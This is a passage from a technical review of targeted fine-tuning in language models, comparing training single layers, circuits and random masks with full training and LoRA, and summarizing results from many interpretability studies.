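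A layer's update can also be useful mainly because other layers changed at the same time, so training that layer alone might give a different result. Two studies of training on human preferences between answers suggest how far the results can differ. *Alignment is Localized* (2025) patched activations from a preference-trained model into its original version and found that nearly all the effect came from a narrow range of middle layers. *Adding Alignment Control to Language Models* (2025) instead trained only the bottom or top layers. On Arena-Hard, a test that compares a model's answers with another model's, Llama 3.1 8B won 24.8% of the time when only the bottom layer was trained and 8.2% when only the top layer was.

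The second study didn't compare these results with training only a middle layer, and the first used just one pair of models. But the results are consistent if a change at the bottom takes effect through the middle layers, where patching would detect it. They also show that ablation is a limited guide to which layer to train. The first and last layers were both critical in the blog post's sweep of Llama 3.1, but training the first was three times as effective as training the last for learning preferences.

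### The missing comparison

No published study seems to correlate ablation damage with layer contribution across the layers of one model, and separate studies allow only a rough comparison. In Qwen models, layer contribution peaks in the middle, while damage to ordinary text prediction usually peaks near the ends. The critical layer for mathematics that Nepal and colleagues found in Qwen 2.5 7B is more than 80% of the way up, well above the contribution peak. Llama 3.1's critical layers for mathematics are near the middle, but the layer contribution study didn't include Llama models.

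Zhang, Hu and colleagues have already trained each of Qwen3-1.7B's 28 layers separately. To complete the experiment, they would only need to ablate each layer and test the model on the same mathematics problems, which would take less compute than the training did. A rank correlation between the damage from ablating a layer and the gain from training it would have to reach about 0.4 to stand out clearly from chance. Since both measures vary with depth, it would also help to check whether layers whose ablation does more damage than their immediate neighbors' also gain more from training.

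## How is fine-tuning confined to a circuit, and what has it achieved?

A layer contains thousands of components, and most of them may have little to do with the skill a researcher wants to improve. Training only a circuit leaves most components unchanged. This may work because ordinary fine-tuning often seems to improve a skill by strengthening a circuit the model already has.

### Strengthening an existing circuit

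Prakash, Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, studied how Llama-7B keeps track of objects. Their prompts place an object in each of seven boxes, as in "The apple is in Box F", and end with "Box F contains the". They found a circuit of 72 attention heads that completed these prompts as accurately as the whole model when they replaced each remaining head's output with its average. They then tested the same 72 heads in three fine-tuned versions of the model.

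| Model | Further training | Accuracy of whole model | Accuracy of the 72 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | None | 66% | 66% |
| Vicuna-7B | Conversations | 67% | 65% |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, with LoRA | 82% | 73% |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, all weights | 82% | 72% |

Random sets of 72 heads scored 1% or less. So the circuit was still present after fine-tuning, and arithmetic training made the circuit better at a task that wasn't in the training data. Patching activations from the fine-tuned circuits into the original model also improved the original model. The circuit works by passing along the position of the right object in the prompt, and most of the improvement came from handling that information better.

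In the two arithmetic models, the 72 heads recover 88% to 89% of the full accuracy, but most of that accuracy was there before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning raised the whole model's accuracy by 16 points, but that of the 72 heads by only 6 or 7. When the researchers searched the models again from scratch, they found circuits of 175 heads that included nearly all the original ones. Training only the original 72 might therefore miss more than half of the gain.

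Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, object that earlier studies used tasks the models could already do fairly well, or trained on general data. They chose tasks that the models did badly at first, such as addition, number sequences and least common multiples, and extracted a circuit at each stage of LoRA training. The circuits kept most of their components, and the share of connections that changed was two to three times the share of components that changed. Connections appeared or disappeared mostly in the middle layers, and the early layers hardly changed.

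This doesn't rule out training only the components already in the circuit. A head's weights determine what it reads from the residual stream and what it adds to it, so training two heads can create a connection between them. But this training can't bring a head that the mask leaves frozen into the circuit.

Wang and colleagues improved LoRA by giving larger corrections to the layers whose connections changed most during fine-tuning. This raised performance by an average of 2.46% over standard LoRA with a similar number of trained weights. Since these changes only appear after fine-tuning, the method seems to need one training run to identify the layers and another to apply the larger corrections.

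### Finding where a solution goes wrong

Nikhil Prakash, who led the entity-tracking study, later helped turn the idea into a training method for mathematics. In *Constructive Circuit Amplification*, Prakash, Ren and colleagues (2025) start with models that can solve many school word problems but sometimes make mistakes. They assume that such a model already has components that favor the right reasoning, but that other components sometimes outweigh them.

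Their problems come from GSM-Symbolic, which has 100 templates based on GSM8K and 50 versions of each. They need a right and a wrong solution for every training problem. They first let the model write a solution by always choosing its most likely next token, then sample less likely tokens until they get a solution with the opposite result. They leave out problems that never produce such a pair.

The next step is to find the token that causes the error in the wrong solution. The simplest choice is the first token where the wrong solution differs from the right one, but that token can be irrelevant to the error. In a problem about 67 fourth graders, the first difference is that the right solution has a comma after "girls" and the wrong one has a period. If the model continues from the period, it still gets the right answer.

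The better method, which they call branching, goes through the wrong solution one token at a time:

1. Give the model the first k tokens of the wrong solution.
2. Let it finish from there, always choosing its likeliest next token.
3. If the final answer is right, add the next token and repeat.
4. If the final answer is wrong, the token just added is the pivotal token.

In the example, the pivotal token is "no", in a sentence about some girls being absent, and the desired token there is "the". The training example consists of the text before that point, the desired token and the undesired one. When the model's usual solution is wrong, the procedure instead looks for the first token in a correct solution that turns the final answer from wrong to right. The search is slow in both cases because every token it tries requires a new completion.

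### Learning which components to amplify

Prakash and colleagues then look for components that favor the desired token when their output is doubled. Each query, key and value part of an attention head gets a mask entry m, as does each MLP neuron. Their formula for the altered output simplifies to

new output = (1 + m) × normal output

An entry of 0 leaves the component alone and an entry of 1 doubles its output. The model's weights stay fixed at this stage. Training adjusts only the mask, keeping every entry between 0 and 1, to minimize

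L = −(logit of desired token − logit of undesired token) + λ × (sum of all mask entries)

The first term lowers the loss when the mask amplifies components that favor the right continuation. The second adds λ to the loss for every component selected, which keeps the mask sparse. Suppose λ is 0.005 and the effects of doubling different components simply add up. If doubling a neuron raises the logit difference by 0.02, selecting it lowers the loss by 0.015, so its mask entry goes to 1. If doubling another neuron raises the difference by only 0.001, selecting it would increase the loss by 0.004, so its entry goes to 0.

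This test is more relevant than ablation to choosing what to train, because it measures the effect of strengthening what a component already does. But training can also change what a component does, so a head that attends to the wrong word might look useless or harmful when doubled, even though retraining it would fix the error.

### Updating only the selected parts

Once the mask is finished, the model goes back to its normal outputs and training updates the weights of the selected components. Freezing a whole layer is easy because no other layer uses its matrices. Heads are harder to separate, because all the heads in a layer share the same few matrices. In the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, each layer has eight query heads, and each head occupies 256 of the 2,048 rows in the query matrix. Gradient masking makes it possible to train some rows and freeze the others:

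```
for each training step:
    loss = error of the whole model on the training examples
    for each weight matrix W:
        G = gradient of loss with respect to W
        G = G * mask_W      # 1 for selected weights, 0 for the rest
        W = W - learning_rate * G
```

Training 1% of the weights doesn't reduce the computation to 1%, because the whole model still has to run and the gradient has to pass back through it. Weight decay, which many training programs use to shrink every weight slightly at each step, would also change weights whose gradient is zero, so the program has to turn it off for those weights or restore their values after each step.

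Prakash and colleagues again use the logit difference as the loss, but without the penalty for selecting components. They train for 50 steps, test the model on separate problems during training, and keep the best version.

### What the mask added

The table shows accuracy on GSM-Symbolic with the branching method, averaged over three random seeds where training used the token pairs.

| Model | Original | Selected components trained | Same training without a mask | LoRA | Components selected |
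|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 80.7% | 88.1% | 87.5% | 85.0% | 0.17% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 41.1% | 52.5% | 53.2% | 57.9% | 1.59% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 74.2% | 78.6% | 78.4% | 79.7% | 0.44% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 73.9% | 79.4% | 80.6% | 74.6% | 0.25% |

The largest gain, 11.4 points, was in the smaller Gemma model. It involved changing 1.59% of components, the largest share in any of the experiments, although the paper describes it as "as little as 1.59%".

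The percentage also makes the circuit sound smaller than it is. Nearly all the components counted are MLP neurons, and each neuron counts as much as a head, even though a head has far more weights. In the smaller Gemma model, the mask selected about 4,000 neurons and about 180 of the 208 query heads, so the circuit is not small in the attention sublayers.

The mask made little difference to accuracy. Without it, the same training on the same examples did slightly worse in two models and slightly better in the other two, and all four differences were about as large as the variation between seeds. The choice of training tokens mattered more. With the mask, training on the first differing token gained 2.6 to 4.1 points, compared with 4.4 to 11.4 for the pivotal token. So most of the improvement seems to come from knowing where the solution went wrong rather than which components to train.

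LoRA did better than masked training in two models and worse in the other two. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the mask, because LoRA was trained on the ordinary training problems instead of the token pairs. The only other baselines reported are the original model and unmasked training. None of the baselines used a random mask of the same size, so the experiment can't show whether the selected components were better to train than others.

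The researchers also tested for side effects on MMLU, TriviaQA and TruthfulQA, which checks whether a model repeats common misconceptions. With the pivotal tokens, the largest fall in any score was 0.6 points both with and without the mask, so the mask didn't clearly protect other abilities either. It did seem to help in one case with the simpler choice of tokens, where the larger Gemma model's TriviaQA score fell by 4.0 points without the mask and 0.4 with it.

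It isn't clear how widely the gains in mathematics apply. For every template used in training, the test contained other versions of the same problem. Scores on MMLU's science and mathematics questions rose by at most 0.8 points. *Reforming the Mechanism* (2026) describes the underlying difficulty as a trade-off between generality (extending a correction to other tasks that need the same reasoning) and locality (leaving other reasoning unchanged). A narrow update can score well on locality simply because it changes little beyond the training problems.

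### Adapting to languages with little data

Nur'aini, Purwarianti and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Transfer Accuracy*, wanted to train models to recognize sentiment in four languages of Indonesia (Acehnese, Buginese, Javanese and Minangkabau) from only 25 to 100 examples each. Full fine-tuning on so few examples can easily damage what the model has already learned, so they looked for the circuit the model uses for the same task in Indonesian and trained only that circuit on the new language.

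To score each head, they subtracted its average output over Indonesian examples from its output on the current text, then estimated how much the difference favored the correct label over the others. Working backward from the model's output, they selected the highest-scoring heads, then the heads that fed into those, and finally dropped heads whose removal made little difference. This left about 63 of the 512 heads in the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. Ablating them reduced accuracy in Indonesian by a relative 53%.

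Circuit-targeted supervised fine-tuning masks the gradient so that training changes only these heads and the small normalization layers, which make up about 2.4% of the model's weights. The table shows average accuracy across the four languages and all amounts of training data.

| Test | Before training | Circuit | LoRA | All weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment in the new language | 49.8% | 54.4% | 50.3% | 55.3% |
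| Sentiment in Indonesian | 73.5% | 69.5% | 73.0% | 62.4% |
| Emotion in Indonesian | 41.3% | 40.2% | 41.1% | 6.1% |
| Topic in Indonesian | 51.3% | 69.3% | 48.5% | 12.2% |

Training the circuit produced nearly the same gain in the new languages as training all the weights, and did far less damage to the other tasks. Results ranged from a gain of 9.3 points in Minangkabau to a loss of about 2 points in Acehnese. Training the selected heads alone gave 54.2% on average, while training only the normalization layers gave 50.7%, so the heads accounted for most of the gain. But training random heads outside the circuit produced about the same gain in the new languages.

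The last two rows probably measure more than forgetting. The five emotions appear in equal numbers, so guessing would get 20% right, but the fully trained model got only 6%. It was probably answering "positive" or "negative" when asked for an emotion. The rise in topic accuracy after circuit training is also unlikely to reflect new knowledge about topics, since the model had trained only on sentiment. It may have learned to answer with a single label, as both tests require.

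Full training did damage this model more broadly, raising perplexity on Indonesian Wikipedia from 14.2 to 135.7, while circuit training left it at 14.1. In the 3-billion-parameter version, full training raised perplexity only from 9.6 to 16.1, but emotion accuracy still fell to 1%, which fits the idea that the model was giving the wrong kind of label.

Nur'aini and colleagues used the same learning rate and number of passes through the data for every method, and they acknowledge that they didn't tune each one separately. This may have favored some methods over others. Full training might cause less forgetting with smaller updates. LoRA trained only 0.07% as many weights as full training and barely improved in the new languages, so it might need larger updates.

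They also say that the method can only adapt a skill the model already has. They had to train their models in English before trying the method on a harder task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The 1-billion-parameter Llama still scored only 47% in English, where guessing would score about a third. Circuit training then raised its average score in four other languages by only 2.4 points.

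### Training the weights that matter least

To avoid forgetting, one could also do the opposite and train the parts that the model's general abilities depend on least. *LoKI* (Wang, Ping and colleagues) uses a gradient method to estimate how much each row of an MLP sublayer's output matrix contributes to answers on MMLU. It then trains the lowest-scoring rows, the same number in every layer, and freezes everything else.

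The researchers tested LoKI on Llama 3.1 8B, which they trained to call software tools. Training 30% of the rows gave 58.9% accuracy, compared with 58.3% for an existing LoRA version. On six general tests, LoKI lost an average of 1.2% of the model's original performance, while LoRA lost 16.1%. However, LoKI trained 563 million weights, compared with 42 million for LoRA.

They also trained a smaller Qwen model to judge search results, using three ways to choose 10% of the rows:

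| Rows trained | Average loss on general tests |
|---|---|
| Lowest-scoring rows in each layer | 8.9% |
| Lowest-scoring rows anywhere | 30.5% |
| Highest-scoring rows anywhere | 39.0% |

Spreading the trained rows evenly over the layers reduced forgetting much more than choosing low-scoring rows instead of high-scoring ones did. The main experiments didn't test randomly chosen rows spread evenly over the layers, so they don't show how much the scores help once the layers are balanced.

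LoKI and Constructive Circuit Amplification are consistent with each other because they measure importance on different things. Both methods would choose a component that mattered a great deal for the new task and very little for everything else.

### Repairing a model without training it

In August 2026, a researcher reported repairing a misaligned model by patching 17 attention heads. The model was a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 that gave dangerous medical advice after LoRA fine-tuning. The researcher ran the original and fine-tuned models on the same question and replaced the outputs of the 17 heads in the fine-tuned model with those from the original, without changing any weights.

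To find the heads, the researcher divided the model into 784 heads and 224 groups of MLP neurons, and used the size of the LoRA changes to choose 200 to test. The researcher patched each one separately, then built a set by adding them one at a time, keeping an addition only if it made the answers safer without lowering a science score too much. All 17 heads in the final set were in layers 12 to 19. Another language model then judged answers to 36 new medical questions without knowing which model had written them.

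| Model | Safe | Borderline | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 30 | 5 | 1 |
| Fine-tuned on bad advice | 3 | 4 | 29 |
| Fine-tuned, with 17 heads patched | 27 | 8 | 1 |
| Fine-tuned, with safe examples in the prompt | 23 | 4 | 9 |

The patched model still answered every question correctly on an easy science test. Patching also worked in Llama 3.1 8B, where it raised the number of safe answers from 3 to 19 out of 30. The original model gave 24. But the experiment was small, with one training run per model, and the repair requires keeping both models in memory.

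The result also doesn't show that these 17 heads are the ones to train. The LoRA corrections were in the MLP sublayers, so the heads' weights were presumably the same in both models. Their outputs differed because the altered MLPs had changed their inputs. Copying the original heads' weights into the fine-tuned model would then do nothing. As in the earlier "Nobel Peace" example, patching a component can restore a behavior even when that component only passes on a change made elsewhere. Training the heads might still teach them to compensate for the altered MLPs, but the researcher didn't test this.

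### Training a single number

The smallest fine-tune of this kind changed one number in a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. It relied on work by Goodfire, an interpretability company, which had split the model's weight matrices into pieces that are each the product of two vectors. Each piece reads one direction in its input and writes one direction in its output. Goodfire's method aims for a split in which most pieces can be switched off on any given text without changing the model's predictions, so that each piece handles something fairly specific. A language model then labeled the pieces from the texts that activated them.

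If u and v are the two vectors of a piece of matrix W, the fine-tune changes the matrix to

W′ = W + (m − 1)uvᵀ

Only m is trainable. It starts at 1, which leaves W unchanged. A value of 0 removes the piece, and a negative value reverses its effect. The aim was to destroy the model's ability to predict German text without harming its ability to predict English.

The first attempt trained 16 such numbers, but most of those pieces responded to foreign languages in general, and the model got worse at French and Spanish too. Only one piece had a label that mentioned German and no other language. Training that piece's number alone made the model as bad at German as guessing tokens at random, with little harm to its English, French or Spanish. It did harm the model's Italian, and a closer look suggested that the piece wasn't specific to German. The best solution made m negative.

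This took about four tokens of German, compared with 32 for a LoRA correction on every matrix. The four tokens don't include the large amount of text, some of it German, already used for the decomposition and labeling.

Restricting training to the matrix containing the German piece wasn't enough to keep the change specific to German. A LoRA correction applied only to that matrix also removed German, but it did a lot of damage to French, Spanish and Italian. Fixing the directions u and v made the single-number update much more selective, but it also limits what the update can do. It can strengthen, weaken or reverse something the model already computes, but it couldn't teach the model a language it had never seen.

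## Does a circuit found by analysis beat a random choice of the same size?

When training only a circuit improves a model, training a random selection of the same size might have worked just as well. The tests of Constructive Circuit Amplification didn't include this comparison. In Nur'aini and colleagues' experiments, the model learned the new languages about as well when they trained random heads outside the circuit as when they trained the circuit. Two other studies compared circuits with random selections directly, and neither found a clear advantage for the circuits.

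### Training 30% of a model

Seth and colleagues used their toolkit, CircuitKIT, to fine-tune the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 on BoolQ, the yes-or-no questions from their pruning experiment. Each selection method ranked the model's components, and training updated only the top 30%. They compared this with training a random 30% and with training every weight. All the runs trained on the same 500 questions with the same settings and were tested on 300 others.

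The table shows accuracy on BoolQ and perplexity on Wikipedia text. Perplexity was 11.05 before training. The first three methods look for circuits. Taylor is a standard pruning method that ranks parts by gradients.

| Method | Accuracy: selected 30% | Random 30% | All weights | Perplexity: selected 30% | Random 30% | All weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBCircuit | 69.7% | 66.7% | 67.7% | 12.1 | 11.7 | 14.2 |
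| EAP-IG | 67.0% | 66.3% | 66.3% | 12.0 | 13.9 | 20.6 |
| EAP | 65.3% | 65.7% | 68.3% | 14.1 | 13.8 | 22.0 |
| Taylor | 69.0% | 66.3% | 66.3% | 11.6 | 13.9 | 20.6 |

IBCircuit's lead of 3.0 points over the random mask is nine questions out of 300. The three runs of full training differed by up to 2 points, so IBCircuit's lead could easily be chance. Over eight selection methods and two models, the average difference between the selected and random masks was −0.001, or a tenth of a point in favor of the random ones. One of the methods could still work despite that average, but finding it would take repeated runs, and Seth and colleagues used a single random seed.

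BoolQ may also have been too easy a test. The model scored 41.3% on it before this training but 75.5% in the pruning experiment, which used a different test procedure. Some of the improvement therefore probably came from learning to answer in the expected form, which almost any large part of the model might be able to learn.

Perplexity depended on how much of the model was trained. It ended between 11.6 and 14.1 with every mask, selected or random, and between 14.2 and 22.0 with full training. Freezing any 70% of the model limits how far it can drift.

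These runs, like the pruning and low-precision experiments described earlier, are part of *Faithfulness Is Not Actionability*, a wider audit by the same group. Selection mattered far more in pruning than in fine-tuning. The model kept 99% of its accuracy when pruned using IBCircuit's selection, but only 51.9% when pruned at random. Seth and colleagues explain that a pruning mistake can't be undone, whereas in fine-tuning the components left out keep working and the trained ones can adapt to them.

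### Measuring how a circuit moves

In *Navigating by Old Maps*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) suspected a different problem: training may change which components the model uses, so a circuit found beforehand may be out of date by the end. They tracked this with three measures, treating each weight matrix in an attention head or MLP as one component.

Circuit distance measures how much the connections have changed in importance. For each connection, the researchers patch in an activation from another input and record the effect I on the output, then compare the effects before and after training:

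circuit distance = sum over all connections of |I_after − I_before|

If three connections have effects of 5, 3 and 0 before training and 2, 3 and 4 afterwards, the distance is 3 + 0 + 4 = 7. The researchers also scale the total so they can compare tasks.

Circuit stability measures how consistently the search ranks the connections. The search finds one circuit from a random fifth of the task's examples and another from a second random fifth, and stability is the rank correlation between the two rankings. A low value suggests that the model hasn't learned one consistent way of doing the task.

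Circuit conflict measures how far two tasks compete for the same components. Counting shared components would overstate this, because a task that can use either of two components doesn't need the shared one. The researchers therefore combine noising and denoising to learn whether a connection is required or has a substitute, and write each circuit as a logical formula. A solver then looks for the smallest group of clauses from the two formulas that can't all be true together, and the conflict is the number of clauses in that group.

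They fine-tuned Mistral 7B and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on one target task at a time. The training objective also included OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, so that the models would keep an ability they already had. These are results for Mistral on two skills and two sets of facts, with distances in units of 0.00001:

| Task | Distance, attention | Distance, MLP | Stability, attention | Stability, MLP |
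|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuing a repeated sequence (Induction) | 1.65 | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.85 |
| Reversing a list | 1.54 | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| Facts from FEVER | 1.15 | 0.46 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| Facts from zsRE | 1.20 | 0.41 | 0.86 | 0.94 |

Attention circuits moved more than MLP circuits on all four tasks. Chen and colleagues conclude that skills, which depend mainly on attention, move during training, while knowledge, which depends more on MLPs, mostly stays where it is. But part of the gap between attention and MLPs may come from the formula. It adds up changes over connections, and attention has far more matrices than the MLPs because every head has its own. Comparing tasks avoids this problem, and both kinds of circuit moved less for facts than for skills.

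Circuits changed even when the researchers trained Mistral on sets of 500 examples it already answered correctly. Attention distances for these sets were between 0.80 and 1.06, compared with 1.35 to 1.89 for tasks on which the model had started below 40%.

Some of this distance may come from the search rather than from movement. Attention stabilities of 0.6 to 0.9 mean that two searches of the same model, using different examples, can rank the connections rather differently. The paper doesn't report the distance between two such searches, which would show how much of it the search accounts for. Bayat Makou and colleagues also found that different-looking circuits can belong to one mechanism, so a distance between circuits doesn't necessarily mean that the mechanism changed.

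Training can change which circuit is enough for a task, and *Circuit Condensation* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) does this on purpose. Its method removes the least important connections, trains a LoRA correction so that what remains reproduces the original model's predictions, and repeats, undoing any cut that does too much harm. In 30 of 32 combinations of task and model, this produced a smaller circuit than the best search of the unaltered model, on average about an eighth of the size. With the weights frozen, the same procedure gave a larger circuit in 29 of the 32. For the John and Mary task, the condensed circuit used 24 heads, while a search of the unaltered model needed 61 for similar accuracy.

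### Training 800 components

Chen and colleagues tested whether the original circuit is a useful guide by training Mistral in three ways: training all the weights, only the 800 components of the task's circuit (roughly a fifth of the total), or only 800 random components with the same mix of attention and MLP matrices.

On five tasks, including arithmetic, Boolean logic and judging sentiment, training only the circuit was more accurate than training everything and conflicted less with the science questions. But it had no substantial advantage over training random components. The researchers suggest that having fewer weights to adjust made training easier in both cases.

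The arithmetic results are hard to interpret because the paper's text and appendix conflict. According to the text, accuracy never rose above its starting level, so the comparison would mostly show which method lowered accuracy the least. But a table in the appendix gives a gain of 32.6 points for ordinary training on arithmetic.

Other researchers had reported that circuits clearly beat random choices for unlearning, training a model to lose an ability or some knowledge. Chen and colleagues thought this was because those studies mostly removed facts, whose circuits move less. They compared unlearning WMDP-Bio, a set of questions about hazardous biology, with unlearning Induction. They measured forgetting as the share of wrong answers on the removed task.

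| Task | Components trained | Forgetting | Accuracy on science questions | Distance, attention | Distance, MLP | Conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio | All | 68.5% | 46.7% | 0.84 | 0.57 | 1,055 |
| WMDP-Bio | Random | 71.6% | 44.1% | 1.12 | 0.96 | 1,242 |
| WMDP-Bio | Circuit | 73.6% | 45.7% | 1.05 | 0.74 | 1,091 |
| Induction | All | 87.3% | 32.4% | 1.25 | 0.89 | 1,233 |
| Induction | Random | 95.2% | 35.9% | 1.59 | 1.05 | 1,153 |
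| Induction | Circuit | 95.5% | 36.7% | 1.56 | 1.11 | 1,129 |

For WMDP-Bio, the circuit beat the random selection by 2.0 points on forgetting and 1.6 on the science questions. For Induction, it led by only 0.3 and 0.8. This fits the researchers' explanation, but the benefit for knowledge is small, and one task of each kind is not enough to establish a general difference between knowledge and skills. The researchers say results varied little across five seeds but don't give the variation for this table.

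### An out-of-date map

Suppose a task depends on components B1 and B2 before training, and full training would shift it to A1 and A2. Training only B1 and B2 freezes A1 and A2, the components the model would have come to use. Chen and colleagues think this explains why circuits did no better than random selections. In the unlearning experiment, the circuits also moved further under restricted training than under full training. The researchers take this as a sign that the frozen components had been needed.

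If the researchers are right, a circuit should do better when it includes more of the components that will matter later. They tried nine circuit sizes on arithmetic, from 500 to 4,000 components, and report that circuits of 3,000 to 3,500 did best and beat random selections. But across all nine sizes, accuracy ranged only from 71% to 76% for circuits and from 72% to 75% for random selections. The best circuits contained nearly 80% of all components, so a random selection of the same size would include most of the same ones. The researchers say that training this much of the model is close to training all of it.

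A more direct test is to train all the weights, find the circuit in the trained copy, then return to the original model and train only those components. On arithmetic, this substantially improved accuracy on both the target task and the science questions. The method isn't practical, because it requires the full training run it is supposed to replace, but the result suggests that a better choice of components exists.

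Gradients could provide the same information with less compute, because they show how training will first change the weights. Circuits found with EAP, which uses gradients, moved less during training than those found with two other methods. On arithmetic, the distance was 1.27 with EAP, 1.42 with ACDC and 1.55 with a method that learns a mask. But a circuit that moves less isn't always a better one to train. The arithmetic accuracies were 73%, 71% and 74%, respectively, so the circuit that moved most had the highest accuracy. On a pronoun task, EAP had both the smallest distance and the highest accuracy.

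### Predicting the circuit before training

Three of the same researchers then tried to predict the later circuit without training the whole model. Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Static Interpretability*, start with a very small training run, using 1% of the data and 1% of the usual learning rate. This changes the weights slightly and gives the initial direction of training. They then estimate how each component's importance would change if the weights moved K times as far in that direction:

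future importance ≈ current importance + ½ × (rate at the start + rate at the end) × K

Each rate is the change in importance per step, where a step is the change made by the small training run. Suppose component A has an importance of 2, rising by 0.1 per step at the start and 0.3 per step at the end. With K = 20, its predicted importance is 2 + ½ × 0.4 × 20 = 6. Component B has an importance of 5, falling steadily by 0.1 per step, so its predicted importance is 3. A therefore has the higher predicted importance, although a search of the current model would choose B.

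Nobody knows in advance how far training will go, so the researchers averaged the predictions for ten values of K, drawn from 10 to 80 for tasks the model could hardly do and from 0 to 10 for those it had largely mastered. They set these ranges by comparing predictions with fully trained models. They also built a small network to predict K, but it too learned from fully trained models.

Two experiments on Mistral 7B tested the predictions. One trained the highest-ranked 20% of individual weights. The other applied LoRA to every matrix but gave larger corrections to the higher-ranked ones.

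| How they ranked the parts | Boolean logic, 20% of weights | Arithmetic, 20% of weights | Boolean logic, LoRA | Arithmetic, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ranking, ordinary training | 69.3% | 15.7% | 99.7% | 71.8% |
| At random | 88.3% | 43.8% | 99.6% | 76.4% |
| Importance before training | 87.5% | 55.8% | 99.8% | 83.5% |
| Importance after the small training run | 92.8% | 87.2% | 100.0% | 99.6% |
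| Predicted importance | 98.5% | 98.8% | 100.0% | 100.0% |

On arithmetic, even the ranking from before training beat a random one, by 12.1 points in the first test and 7.1 in the second. This differs from the result in *Navigating by Old Maps*, although the model was the same. On Boolean logic and a collection of language tests, the two rankings were within a point of each other.

In the arithmetic comparison, each question offered seven options, some of them nonsense, so guessing would get about 14% right. Training all the weights reached only 15.7%, so that run learned almost nothing. Some of the other differences may therefore reflect how well each selection of weights suited the learning rate, and tuning the rate separately for each selection would make the comparison fairer.

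The method ranks components mainly by how much it predicts training will change them. Even for the highest-ranked components, importance in the existing circuit was less than a tenth of the predicted change. That may be why the method works better than circuit analysis, but it also means that its success isn't evidence for choosing components by their current role.

Chen and colleagues also measured how well each ranking matched a fully trained model on four tasks often used in circuit research, including the John and Mary task. Of the 50 most important components after training, the ranking from before training included 9 to 12, and the predicted ranking included 14 to 18. A random 50 from the more than 2,000 components would include about one. The ranking from before training is therefore incomplete but far better than chance. If a random selection still trains as well as the circuit, the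 missing components can't be the whole explanation, and for many tasks it may matter little which components are trained.

The small training run also suggests that knowing the final circuit may matter less than having gradients from the training data. The ranking taken after that run included 9 to 11 of the 50 components in the fully trained model's circuit, no better overall than the original ranking. Yet using it raised arithmetic accuracy from 55.8% to 87.2% in the first test. The link is uncertain because the researchers measured overlap and accuracy on different tasks.

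### Why some studies find a benefit

Many positive reports compare a circuit only with full training or ordinary LoRA. Circuits also did well on that comparison in *Navigating by Old Maps*, but comparing them with random selections showed that the choice of components had contributed little.

The random selections were also large, at about 20% to 30% of the model. If only a small part of the model can learn a task, a random selection that large will often include some of it. A stricter test would shrink both selections until the random one began to fail. They may have to be very small, since Adewuyi and colleagues matched full reinforcement learning by training a random 1% of the weights.

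Another advantage of a random mask is that its components are usually spread over many layers. In Zhang, Hu and colleagues' experiments, training layer 10 alone recovered about four times as much of the gain from full training as training layer 24 alone. A mask spread over the whole model would include weights from both layers. So one layer can be much better to train than another even when a circuit does no better than a random mask.

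The model may also have several circuits that can do the same task, as Chen and colleagues found in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*. If training can improve any of them, choosing the one that a search happened to find would bring little advantage. They didn't fine-tune the circuits, so this is a guess.

Of the two studies of Mistral, *Navigating by Old Maps* trained the model on a target task and the science questions together, while *Beyond Static Interpretability* trained it on the target task and tested other abilities afterwards. The second study found its largest benefits in arithmetic, which the model could hardly do at first in the format tested. As the problems gained more digits and steps, the ranking from before training and the one from the small training run both did much worse, but the predicted ranking did not. All the answers were single tokens, so we don't know whether this would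 also be true of long written solutions.

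## When is targeted fine-tuning better than training the whole model?

Someone without the resources to train a whole model can apply LoRA to every layer instead of picking one. This takes about as little memory as training one layer, requires no search for a target, and often works as well as full training. Training a single layer or circuit is worthwhile only if it gives better accuracy, fewer side effects or lower resource use than LoRA on every layer.

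### The case for LoRA on every layer

*LoRA Without Regret* (Schulman, 2025) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning at ranks from 1 to 512. The rank is the width of LoRA's two thin matrices, and it limits how much information the correction to the weights can hold. LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized supervised datasets as long as it was applied to the MLP sublayers and had enough parameters to store the information in the data.

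We can roughly estimate how many trainable parameters are enough. Networks can store about 2 bits per parameter, and a typical text contains about 1 bit per token that a language model can't already predict. At rank 16, LoRA on all the layers of Llama 3.1 8B has about 44 million parameters, so it can store about 88 million bits, or everything new in about 88 million tokens. Fine-tuning usually needs less capacity than this, because learning something general from a text takes fewer bits than memorizing it. When the data exceed LoRA's capacity, the model keeps improving but learns less efficiently than it would with full training.

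Reinforcement learning requires far less capacity. In one of Schulman's experiments, a Llama model wrote 32 answers to each of about 10,000 problems. At one bit per answer, that comes to about 320,000 bits. LoRA at rank 1 has about 3 million parameters, and it matched full training. Schulman chose Llama because Qwen's general training included data that improved its mathematics. The success of very small updates therefore isn't limited to Qwen.

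LoRA on the MLP sublayers alone did as well as LoRA on everything, while LoRA on attention alone did worse, even with about the same number of parameters (0.25 billion for attention and 0.24 billion for the MLPs). But these experiments compared kinds of matrix and applied LoRA at every depth, so they don't test training one complete layer and freezing the other 31.

Schulman's explanation does suggest a disadvantage for single layers. To a first approximation, a training step on example j changes the prediction for example i in proportion to

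K(i, j) = g_i · g_j

where g_i and g_j are the gradients for the two examples. This product is a sum over all the weights, so it splits into one term for each layer. LoRA on every layer keeps roughly the whole sum and starts learning in much the same way as full training. Training one layer keeps one term. A higher learning rate can make that term larger, but if the gradients of two similar examples line up only in other layers, training this layer on one example won't help with the other.

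Supervised results for Llama 2 7B fit this account. *Dominant-Layer ZO* tested training each of the 32 layers alone with ordinary gradients. Many early and middle layers produced substantial gains, but no single layer consistently matched full training across the three tasks.

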